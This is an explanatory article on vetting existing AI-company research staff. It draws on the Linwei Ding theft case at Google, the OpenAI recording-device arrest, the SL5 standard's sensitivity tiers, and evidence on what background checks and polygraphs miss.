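# Applying Personnel Vetting to AI Research Staff Who Were Hired Without It

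## Why AI companies are vetting people they already employ

Personnel vetting is the process of gathering and assessing information about a person to decide whether an organization can trust them with sensitive access. Governments have long vetted the officials, soldiers and contractors who handle their secrets, and they grant a personnel clearance to people they decide are eligible for access to classified information. The companies that build the most advanced AI developed outside that system. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta hired most of their researchers on ordinary commercial terms, and those researchers now work with material that foreign governments and rival firms want. The obvious target is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Chip designs,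 source code and unpublished methods are also worth stealing.

Security specialists have begun to urge AI companies to vet their staff, though not as a top priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda developed with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. The agenda includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, which companies and governments would have to build together, but the participants did not score it among their ten most important areas. The idea is fairly simple to apply to new recruits but harder to apply to incumbents, meaning people who already have the job and its access when vetting is introduced.

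### What vetting adds to a hiring check

Vetting starts with disclosure, when the person fills in a form about past addresses and jobs, money, foreign contacts and outside work. An investigator then checks the answers against records and, in deeper versions, interviews people who know the person. Next comes adjudication, in which someone uses written criteria to decide the case, including how much weight to give findings such as a debt or a brother abroad. People who pass are then monitored. A reinvestigation repeats the background investigation after a set period or a triggering event, while continuous vetting uses automated checks to look for new records, such as an arrest.

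An ordinary commercial check is much less thorough. Typically the employer pays a screening firm to confirm the applicant's identity, past jobs and degrees and to search criminal records. This happens once, between the offer and the first day, and isn't repeated if nothing alarming turns up. The check can catch a forged degree but is unlikely to catch a concealed relationship with a foreign state. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that a technology company has no way to know that a new employee draws a second salary from a program tied to the Chinese military, because no law requires anyone to disclose it. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose group helps companies defend themselves against this kind of theft, so he benefits if the problem looks large. Still, his point about disclosure holds for any employer that relies on what applicants choose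 to tell it.

Many companies also log what their staff do on the network and look for odd behavior, a practice known as insider-risk monitoring. It overlaps with vetting, but it covers conduct on company systems, while continuous vetting covers records about the person's life outside them. A company can do extensive insider-risk monitoring without any continuous vetting.

### Applicants and incumbents

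Rejecting an applicant keeps them out of the company, but a current employee has already read the code and sat in the meetings, and revoking their access doesn't erase what they remember. If the company gets the decision wrong, it may also anger a loyal researcher who knows a lot.

Current employees also have more to lose from vetting than applicants do. An applicant who fails a check loses an offer, but an employee can lose a job and any unvested equity, meaning shares the employer has promised but that become the employee's own only after a set period of service. Those shares can be worth a lot to a researcher a few months short of a vesting date. Employees hired without vetting also never agreed to it. Applicants who dislike the questions can withdraw before signing a contract, whereas these employees signed theirs, perhaps years ago, with an employer that did not ask them. An employee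 who faces adverse action, meaning a decision such as loss of access, demotion or dismissal that rests on a check, could therefore fairly say that the employer changed the terms after they signed.

An employer does, however, know far more about a current employee than about an applicant. It has years of the employee's work, network logs, and colleagues who would notice a change. For most staff, this record perhaps makes a background investigation nearly redundant. But in the case that AI companies have had most reason to study, the employee's record looked fine for years.

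### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding started as a software engineer at Google in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, three years into the job. He copied material into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2, 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a specialized network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models, but prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model itself.

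Within a month of the first upload, the head of a young Beijing company was emailing Ding about becoming its chief technology officer, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and joined investor meetings there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded and was running his own company in Shanghai, and he did not tell Google about either company.

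Google did not discover Ding's first upload until about nineteen months after he made it. In early December 2023, it noticed a new upload, which he had made from China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed an affidavit that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* states that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, which puts the download after the affidavit. Google learned only around December 29 that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as a chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

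Google already had safeguards, according to the US Department of Justice. It logged data transfers, gave staff access to the relevant secrets only if their duties required it, automatically limited network access for employees traveling in China, and had an alert for anyone who seemed to be in two places at once. Every employee had also promised not to take conflicting outside work. Ding still got a colleague to scan his badge at the office door in California while he was in China. Rank would have been a poor guide to whom to vet. Google called Ding a junior employee, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reported, but his duties gave him access to the designs of its supercomputing centers.

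A better check in 2019 would almost certainly have found none of this, since Ding was not yet involved with either Chinese company. A reinvestigation in 2022 or 2023 would have asked about outside employment, but he would presumably have lied, since he concealed it throughout. A search of public sources might have exposed him, because he and his partners were not discreet. The Beijing company's chief executive introduced him to investors as its technology chief in April 2023, but the main run of uploads ended just two weeks later. Repeat checks could realistically have caught him sooner, but only after he had taken most of the files.

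In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the trial judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood, though the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's sentence was one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s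 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October.

People who want more vetting often cite Ding as a spy for a foreign state, but since August that description is no longer safe to use. The remaining account is in some ways more awkward for Google, because it means a disorganized thief working for his own profit got past its controls for a year and a half.

### The recording device at OpenAI

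The other case that changed attitudes is recent and has not gone to trial. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, and that the recorder had been there for about two days. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

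As the Associated Press summarized it in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint rests largely on Alfozan's conduct inside the building. Cameras recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. He had repeatedly asked an internal tool about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. After the device was found, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

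Prosecutors have since added allegations that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, as Moon (2026) reported in late November in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. These allegations do not flatly contradict OpenAI's statement, which came six weeks earlier and concerned narrower categories, but they make it less reassuring. A judge first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). He was released on bond in November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). By early December, the government was asking a judge to return him to custody (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

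The alleged royal contact matters most for vetting because government background investigations routinely cover foreign contacts and commercial ones do not. The usual hiring check would not have covered the contact if it began before July 2025, and no hiring check could have found it if it began later. Alfozan had also worked at Meta, according to his LinkedIn profile, and experience at another large technology company tends to reassure commercial screeners.

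Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the news. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to five people who spoke to Reuters, staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some left meetings with leaders and the board believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept research documents on GitHub and Slack. The repository's disorder may once have made sensitive material hard to find, but an AI agent can now search it easily.

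OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict controls, that the shared repository does not hold the model weights, and that it invests heavily in defense against both insiders and outside attackers. AsiaOne also reported, citing one source, that in August, before anyone found the recorder, an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. The complaints are about how far information spread, which better vetting would not have directly addressed, but they explain why vetting comes up, since a company that lets nearly all its staff read nearly everything has to trust nearly all of them.

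### What the companies do now

Most public information about current practice comes from a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2026, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the investigation. The newspaper reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic has reportedly hired former US intelligence personnel into "internal risk" jobs to monitor the company's own employees. Meta reportedly houses its Superintelligence Lab, the group working on its most advanced models, in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

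The companies have said less publicly. OpenAI told the newspaper only in general terms that it takes protection seriously, but it has appointed people with security experience. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run its corporate security since August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic was more specific, telling the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In 2025 it also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

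Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told the US securities regulator in a filing that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them, Constantin reported. Such a filing carries more weight than a press statement because investors can hold a company to what it says there. An identity check at hiring can address the threat of false identities, but Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, which a hiring check does not address.

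Google DeepMind is the hardest of the four to describe because the fullest public account of its parent company's protections is still the Ding indictment, which covers Google as a whole. In it, the US Department of Justice described badges, logs, training and signed agreements, but did not mention a background investigation before or after hiring.

None of these statements and reports shows that any of the four companies has since vetted the people it hired without vetting. Anthropic's claim of strict vetting comes closest, but it does not distinguish applicants from current employees. The internal-risk teams presumably monitor everyone, including long-serving staff, and a company that locks a building has to decide who gets in. But it can decide by job title or project, without investigating the people it admits.

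## Sorting existing staff into access tiers

A company that decides to vet its existing staff has little reason to investigate everyone equally deeply, because a recruiter who never opens a research file can do far less damage than an engineer who can copy a model. Employers with secrets to protect therefore sort jobs into access tiers, based on how much access each job allows to models, code or facilities, and require deeper vetting for the higher tiers.

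### Rating the job before the person

The sorting begins with position designation, a rating of how much harm someone could do from a given job. The assessor looks at the job's duties and access and ignores who holds it. US agencies weigh two related factors, risk and sensitivity, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, reprint official guidance that explains the difference: risk is the harm that misconduct could do to an organization's efficiency or integrity, and sensitivity is the harm it could do to national security. Together the ratings determine how deep the investigation goes. Agencies can't each invent their own method, because ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require them to use a shared tool called the Position Designation System. (ODNI is the office that oversees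 the US intelligence agencies.)

Rating the job first makes vetting easier to defend to people who never agreed to it. A company can truthfully tell researchers that it didn't single them out, because everyone who can copy model weights goes through the same interview.

The method fits AI companies imperfectly because a government job usually has written duties before anyone fills it, whereas a researcher gains access by moving between projects. A researcher's job title may also reveal little about that access, as Linwei Ding's did at Google. One answer is to rate the material before the jobs. In a forum comment, luiscosio, apparently the Luis Cosio who co-wrote the SL5 standard, described labeling a laboratory's assets by sensitivity, including weights, training data and deployment settings, and then tying access, logging and two-person rules to each label. A job's tier would then depend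 on the most sensitive asset its holder can access.

### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security strategists founded in March 2025, wrote the standard. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed in 2024 for protecting model weights. Defenses at this level could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head both contributed to the standard, although according to the acknowledgments, contributors may not endorse everything in it.

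Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is close to SL5 today. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report that both are at or just below SL3, which keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government.

The standard has a separate scale for staff, with five sensitivity levels from SenL-1 to SenL-5, and the company assigns one to every position. Thiergart and colleagues define only SenL-1, which is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5, which is for "compartmented weight custodian roles", meaning the few people trusted to handle the weights. They leave the middle levels to a separate framework document, but the duties attached to each level roughly indicate who belongs in them.

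Everyone, even at SenL-1, fills in a "Private SF-86", a version of the US government's long background questionnaire that relies on sources an employer can lawfully use. Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 also sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them, mainly through periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel and sign an acknowledgment that some actions need two people. Starting at this level, an investigator interviews the employee and people who know them. SenL-5 custodians go through the same interviews, follow special handling procedures, accept restrictions that continue after they leave, and are intensively monitored while working in closed-off systems.

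The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a job at a higher level or whose monitoring turns up something worrying. The two intervals are surprisingly close, so the company reviews an office manager almost as often as a weight custodian, which adds to investigators' workload at a large company.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is weak against a sophisticated adversary, and they use two-person rules partly to make up for it. Sensitive operations on protected models need approval from two authorized people, and for operations on the weights at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the Red Zones, the hardened rooms that house the protected network. SenL-5 holders may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 holders,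 needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do.

The escort rule makes it hard to keep the top tier small. Every terminal connected to the protected network has to be inside a Red Zone, so researchers who work on that network would spend their days there. A few dozen weight custodians can't do their own jobs and also escort hundreds of colleagues. A company that followed the rule strictly would probably end up moving many ordinary researchers to SenL-5.

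The SL5 Task Force has revised the text since March without issuing a new version. Its *About* (2026), from a working copy of its website, still lists version 0.1, updated on June 4. Its *Security Architecture Overview* keeps the five levels and the escort rule, but the screening rule is different in its undated *Personnel Screening*. A company can either form a partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates under its own rules, including its own timetable for reinvestigation, or use the SenL scale without government participation. The task force considers the partnership stronger but notes that it may need new legal authority, and describes vetting at the highest tiers as still under research.

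According to Just Security, a law and policy site, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help. Gekker and colleagues describe an option between the two paths, in which investigators use selected parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, but no one receives a formal clearance.

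### The order of work for incumbents

The standard's basic rule is to screen people before giving them access, but it is too late to do that for incumbents. The standard allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds compensating controls, meaning extra safeguards that make up for the missing check. It does not set out an order of work for a company where thousands of unvetted people already have access, but the logic of position designation suggests one.

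The work should start with a list of who can reach what, drawn from system permissions and door records rather than organization charts, because people keep permissions from old projects. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, suggest a useful way to divide the list. They want companies to report, confidentially to regulators, roughly how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, how many can fine-tune it (train it further), and how many can reach its weights. They include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company could easily forget. They also ask for the number of people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. On vetting, they ask only for a summary of checks before hiring, so a company could fill in that part without mentioning its existing staff.

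Next, the company removes access that people don't need, because a thief could use any unnecessary permission. Gekker and colleagues note that RAND's 2024 report made this a priority. It is also the easiest step, because the company can do it without using an investigator or accusing anyone. But researchers find useful things in other teams' code, so a company that closes everything off will have to restore access quickly when someone has a good reason.

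The company rates positions after it removes unused access. Otherwise, it will rate many of them according to access that nobody uses, then interview people about their foreign relatives because of a forgotten permission. The standard requires the company to repeat the rating at least once a year and whenever duties or access change significantly.

Vetting then starts at the top tier, where one bad decision could do the most harm. Starting there is also practical, because nobody holds SenL-5 on the first day. Under the escort rule, that means nobody may enter a Red Zone alone or escort anyone else, so the company has to clear a first group before the rest of the system can work. Outside investigators should probably handle those cases, since no insider has yet passed.

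Everyone still in the queue needs a decision on provisional access. In federal vetting, according to RAND, an initial screening comes before the full background investigation and can lead to an interim clearance. An AI company could similarly run quick record checks on all its higher-tier staff and let those without an obvious problem keep working under compensating controls. These could be measures already in the standard and in Delaney and colleagues' guide, such as two-person approval, full logging, limits on how fast anyone can move data, and software that blocks suspicious transfers. The controls slow people down, which gives both the company and the employee a reason to finish the case. Provisional access should also have an end date, because it could otherwise become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

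### Exempting, phasing in or suspending

A company could avoid the queue by exempting incumbents and vetting only recruits. This costs almost nothing and respects the terms incumbents accepted when they joined, but it leaves the people with the most access unvetted for years. If 15% of incumbents leave each year, 61% will still be there after three years. Neither Ding nor Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI, was a new recruit at the time. Under a narrower exemption, incumbents would keep their present access, but the company would vet them when they moved to a more sensitive job. This is easier to defend, though a weight custodian who never changed jobs would never be vetted.

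At the other extreme, a company could suspend each person's access until they pass. The best argument for this is that announcing the vetting in advance would give anyone with something to hide weeks or months to copy files before their interview, and a download can take minutes. But suspension treats every researcher as a suspect and stops the work that the company is trying to protect. It may also push out people who would have passed.

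For most staff, the most workable choice is to phase in vetting by tier and give people provisional access while they wait. The company can reduce the risk from advance warning by cutting access and improving its logs before it mentions background checks. Suspending access until vetting is done makes sense for a small number of permissions, such as copying weights out of their normal storage, where a few people can cover for everyone else.

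### An invented laboratory of 4,000 people

The following laboratory, its numbers and its descriptions of the levels are invented, but the example gives a sense of how long this takes.

| Level | What the staff can do | People before access cuts | People after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SenL-5 | Copy or move model weights | 200 | 60 |
| SenL-4 | Fine-tune models or change training code | 600 | 240 |
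| SenL-3 | Use unreleased models and read research code | 1,200 | 700 |
| SenL-2 | Work on products and internal tools | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| SenL-1 | Use ordinary office systems | 1,000 | 1,800 |

Suppose the laboratory has ten investigators who each complete four interview cases a month, or 40 in total. Before the access cuts, 800 people at SenL-4 and SenL-5 need interviews, which takes 20 months. After the cuts, 300 do, which takes seven and a half. The custodians go first, and the investigators finish all 60 in six weeks, compared with five months for the original 200. Taking unneeded access away from 500 people saves twelve and a half months, more than the same ten investigators could save by working faster.

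New cases lengthen the wait. The time to clear the queue is roughly

months = people waiting ÷ (cases completed per month − new cases per month).

If recruitment and promotion add ten interview cases a month, the 300 take ten months and the original 800 take almost 27. Researchers who have lived in several countries will probably take longer. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens as an unsolved problem.

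Staff in the lower tiers need no interviews, but their questionnaires still need checking. A separate team that checks 400 a month needs just over nine months for the 3,700 people at SenL-1 to SenL-3. Cutting access lengthens this queue by more than a month, because people who leave the top tiers join it. It is still worthwhile, because the team can finish SenL-3 and SenL-2 in under five months and leave the office staff until last.

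After the first checks, the laboratory has to start repeating them. The estimates here assume that a repeat takes as much work as a first check and that the interval for SenL-4 is 14 months, since the standard gives figures only for the highest and lowest levels. Without the cuts, the laboratory would have about 58 repeat interview cases a month, more than its investigators can complete, so it would never catch up. With the cuts, it would have about 22. If a repeat takes half as much work as a first check, the investigators could manage even the larger workload, but they would have little time to check recruits.

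By these figures, if the 300 people in the top two tiers stopped sensitive work until they passed vetting, they would wait almost four months on average, and the laboratory would lose about 94 person-years of sensitive work. If it gave them provisional access instead, it would keep most of that work but accept a risk that it can't measure.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. Its earlier aim, given in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, was three to six months. In six months, the invented laboratory's investigators complete 240 interview cases, enough for all the custodians and three-quarters of SenL-4. To finish everyone in the top two tiers, they would need to complete 50 cases a month, or 100 a month to finish in three months, which is demanding but possible with more investigators.

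These figures hold only if the laboratory has already listed and cut access and rated its positions. If that preparation takes the first two of the six months, the required rate rises to 75 cases a month. The escort rule could cause a longer delay. If the 700 people at SenL-3 also needed unescorted access to Red Zones, the laboratory would have 1,000 people to interview, which would take 25 months at its original pace. Meeting the six-month target would require about 167 cases a month, more than four times what its investigators can complete.

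## What the checks can and cannot find

A company that waits months for investigators to finish needs to know what they are likely to find. The "Private SF-86" in the SL5 standard is based on a federal questionnaire, so the federal process is a good model of what vetting involves.

### The federal process

Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants, divide federal vetting into six steps, though some jobs don't need them all:

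1. An agency makes a conditional job offer and, if the job needs a clearance, sponsors the person for one.
2. The person fills in the questionnaire and, for some jobs, gives fingerprints.
3. The agency runs quick checks of credit, identity, citizenship, and federal financial and law-enforcement databases. It may then grant interim access.
4. An investigator verifies the answers, collects records and, if the job requires it, interviews the person, their references and other contacts.
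5. A trained adjudicator decides the case.
6. The government enrolls the person in continuous vetting.

Someone who needs a clearance must have a sponsor, either a federal agency or a contractor that is already cleared, so an AI company outside the system can't put its researchers forward on its own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, conducts more than 95% of the investigations.

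The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five to ten years. It now runs automated checks on everyone it has vetted, in seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and information specific to the agency. People in riskier jobs get more of these checks. Staff must also update the questionnaire every five years. Between updates, they must report certain life changes and any worrying behavior of their own or a colleague's.

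The agency is trying to speed up its work with AI that makes many small decisions and passes the results to a human. Officials say this takes background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That would shorten the queue, but a faster search of the same records still misses anything they leave out.

### What each check misses

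Much of the public evidence on what checks miss comes from cases of spies who got past them. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyzed 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. The study drew on published sources and was done for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center on personnel security.

An identity check compares a person's documents, and in some federal cases their fingerprints, with official records. It is worth repeating for current staff who were hired remotely. As Gekker and colleagues point out, North Korean operatives have obtained American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, and some ran "laptop farms", where company laptops are kept in one country and used by workers in another. An identity check will not detect someone who spies under their own name.

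A criminal-record search finds arrests and convictions, so it can't find a crime that nobody has noticed. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for months before the company knew, and a search during that time would not have revealed the uploads.

Credit checks look for debt because people who owe money are thought to be easier to bribe, but this theory fits recent spies less well than earlier ones. Money was a motive for 45% of the people in Herbig's data who began spying in the 1980s but 28% of those who began after 1989, and 68% of the later group received no payment. A credit report covers borrowing rather than income, so it would not have shown the salary that a Beijing company offered Ding. Federal investigators can also search for suspicious transactions, but a private employer can't.

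Checking someone's past jobs exposes an invented career, but many spies have real ones. Marta Velazquez worked as a lawyer for several US government agencies while spying for Cuba. She also recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to the Cubans for 17 years. A check of either woman's résumé would have found nothing wrong.

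The check on foreign contacts and travel relies heavily on what people disclose. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii, had a Top Secret clearance that required him to report his contacts with foreigners. He was giving classified information to a Chinese graduate student he was having an affair with, and he changed her name to a man's on the disclosure forms. Travel records can expose some of these lies, but not all. When Velazquez and Montes went to Cuba for training, they first flew to Madrid, where Cuban agents gave them false passports for the rest of the journey, so American records would presumably have shown only a trip to Spain.

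Many spies also have no suspicious foreign contacts until they approach a foreign government themselves. Of the people in Herbig's data who began spying after 1989, 59% volunteered, often by approaching an embassy. The 2008 edition of the PERSEREC study found that 65% of American spies were native born, according to Secrecy News' *The Changing Face*, so a company that concentrated its checks on immigrants would miss many of them.

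Interviews can reveal things that no database holds, such as a grudge or a drinking problem, and they let an investigator ask about gaps in the questionnaire. They work badly when the people who know about the spying are part of it. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for about 30 years with his wife Gwendolyn, who transcribed the secrets he brought home. Friends or relatives brought in 11 of the 27 recruited spies who began after 1989, so a character reference could come from the recruiter.

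Continuous vetting shortens the delay between an event and its discovery if the event leaves a record in a database the system searches. An arrest or a bankruptcy leaves such a record, but Ding's uploads left traces only in Google's own logs.

### The private questionnaire

A company can include many of the government form's questions in its own questionnaire, within the limits of employment and privacy law. According to Gekker and colleagues, government investigations cover finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, patterns of mental health treatment, work history and social media. A company that uses a similar form learns more from honest employees than it did from a hiring check.

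Company vetting has much less power to catch dishonest researchers. Suppose a researcher lists a former classmate who now runs an institute abroad. A federal investigator may be able to find out whether any agency has linked the classmate to a foreign intelligence service, but a company's investigator would mostly have to rely on public sources such as the institute's website. The company also can't search the government's terrorism, border and financial databases. It could probably buy alerts for three of the seven categories in continuous vetting (criminal records, credit and public records), where the law allows, and replace the agency-specific category with its own network logs.

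The penalties for lying on a company's form are also lighter. Gekker and colleagues note that false statements in a government investigation can sometimes have legal consequences beyond the job. A company can dismiss an employee for lying, but this won't worry a spy who expects to leave anyway.

Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from insiders, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. They quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made.

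### What the government has offered

The federal government could fill some of these gaps. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to set up partnerships with AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, practice attacks on AI systems and better protection for data centers. An agency could therefore comply fully without offering any help with vetting.

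The White House also did not specify who would investigate, whether agencies would search intelligence files for a company, how much they would tell the company, or whether its current staff would qualify for the offer. The memorandum gives companies no legal right to receive help and makes everything subject to available funds. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, describes the effort as voluntary.

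For a company with thousands of unvetted staff, the most useful help would probably be a name check, in which an agency searches its files for an employee's name and reports any concern. But the agency might refuse to explain its concern, and the company would then have to decide, without knowing the reason for it, whether to remove the researcher.

The deadline passed in early October, and no agency appears to have announced a vetting program. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no program exists, because much of the government's work with AI companies happens in private. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI remained confidential. The White House also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11. For now, a company planning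 to vet its staff can't count on federal help.

### When insiders turn

Hiring checks are not enough, because many spies start spying after the government has decided to trust them. Of the 209 people in Herbig's data, 138 (about two-thirds) held a security clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Some people are already spies when they apply for the job. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers before he joined the State Department, and told him to look for a job with access to secrets.

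Spies have also been starting later in life. Of the people who began after 1989, 51% were 40 or older, compared with 24% in each of the two earlier periods. Bishop was 59 when he met the student. These figures only indirectly support the idea that people turn to spying after years on the job, because Herbig gives ages rather than years of service, and a person can start a new job at 45.

In several cases, the trigger came after hiring, so no hiring check could have found it. Harold Nicholson, a career CIA officer, blamed a bitter and costly divorce. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, resented the retirement terms the company offered him and took a cache of classified documents when he left.

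Charlton and Brian Orr, an Air Force computer engineer, set documents aside when they saw that they were going to lose access, and tried to sell them after they lost it. After their access ended, ten other people in the data sold or gave away what they remembered. A company can't do much about what people remember, but it can watch for unusual copying in the weeks around an access cut.

How long people spy gives some idea of how often to repeat the checks. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, the authorities stopped 19 before they had passed anything on. Another 14 lasted less than a year, 22 lasted between one and five years, and 12 lasted longer. A reinvestigation every five years would be certain to fall within the careers of only those last 12, while a yearly one would be certain to fall within the careers of 34, about half the group. By this measure, the SL5 standard's interval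 of 13 to 18 months makes more sense than the government's old timetable.

A well-timed check can still miss a spy, but in Nicholson's case one worked. He began selling secrets to the Russians in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph 16 months later. The failure led the authorities to watch him and look into his travel and finances, and they arrested him in November 1996. By then he had given the Russians the names of all the CIA trainees he had worked with.

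The data has serious limits as a guide for AI companies. It covers only Americans whom the authorities identified, so it leaves out foreign employees and presumably the best spies. Most of the cases also involve government secrets. Still, the most important finding for incumbents, that some people with clean records later become spies, doesn't depend on exact percentages. A company that vets its long-serving staff once will learn something about their past, including years that a hiring check could not have covered, but the result will go out of date just as a hiring check does.

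### Why most people a check flags are innocent

A drawback of frequent checks is that most of the people they flag will be innocent, even if the checks are good, because insiders who steal secrets are rare. The standard illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of the US National Academies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The review dealt largely with employee screening at the Department of Energy. In 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen staff unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

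The committee used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and most were of poor quality. The committee concluded that on such questions the test does much better than chance but is far from perfect, at least with people who haven't trained to beat it. Screening is harder because the questions are vaguer. An innocent person knows whether they took a particular file home yesterday, but may be less sure whether they have ever revealed anything to the wrong person.

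The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a generous accuracy index of 0.90 for the test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Examiners can make the test strict or lenient.

| Setting | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal staff flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

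The strict setting flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it finds. The lenient one flags very few loyal employees but misses eight of the ten spies. The committee judged the choice between these settings unacceptable and found the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how likely something is after new evidence:

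share of flagged people who are guilty = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

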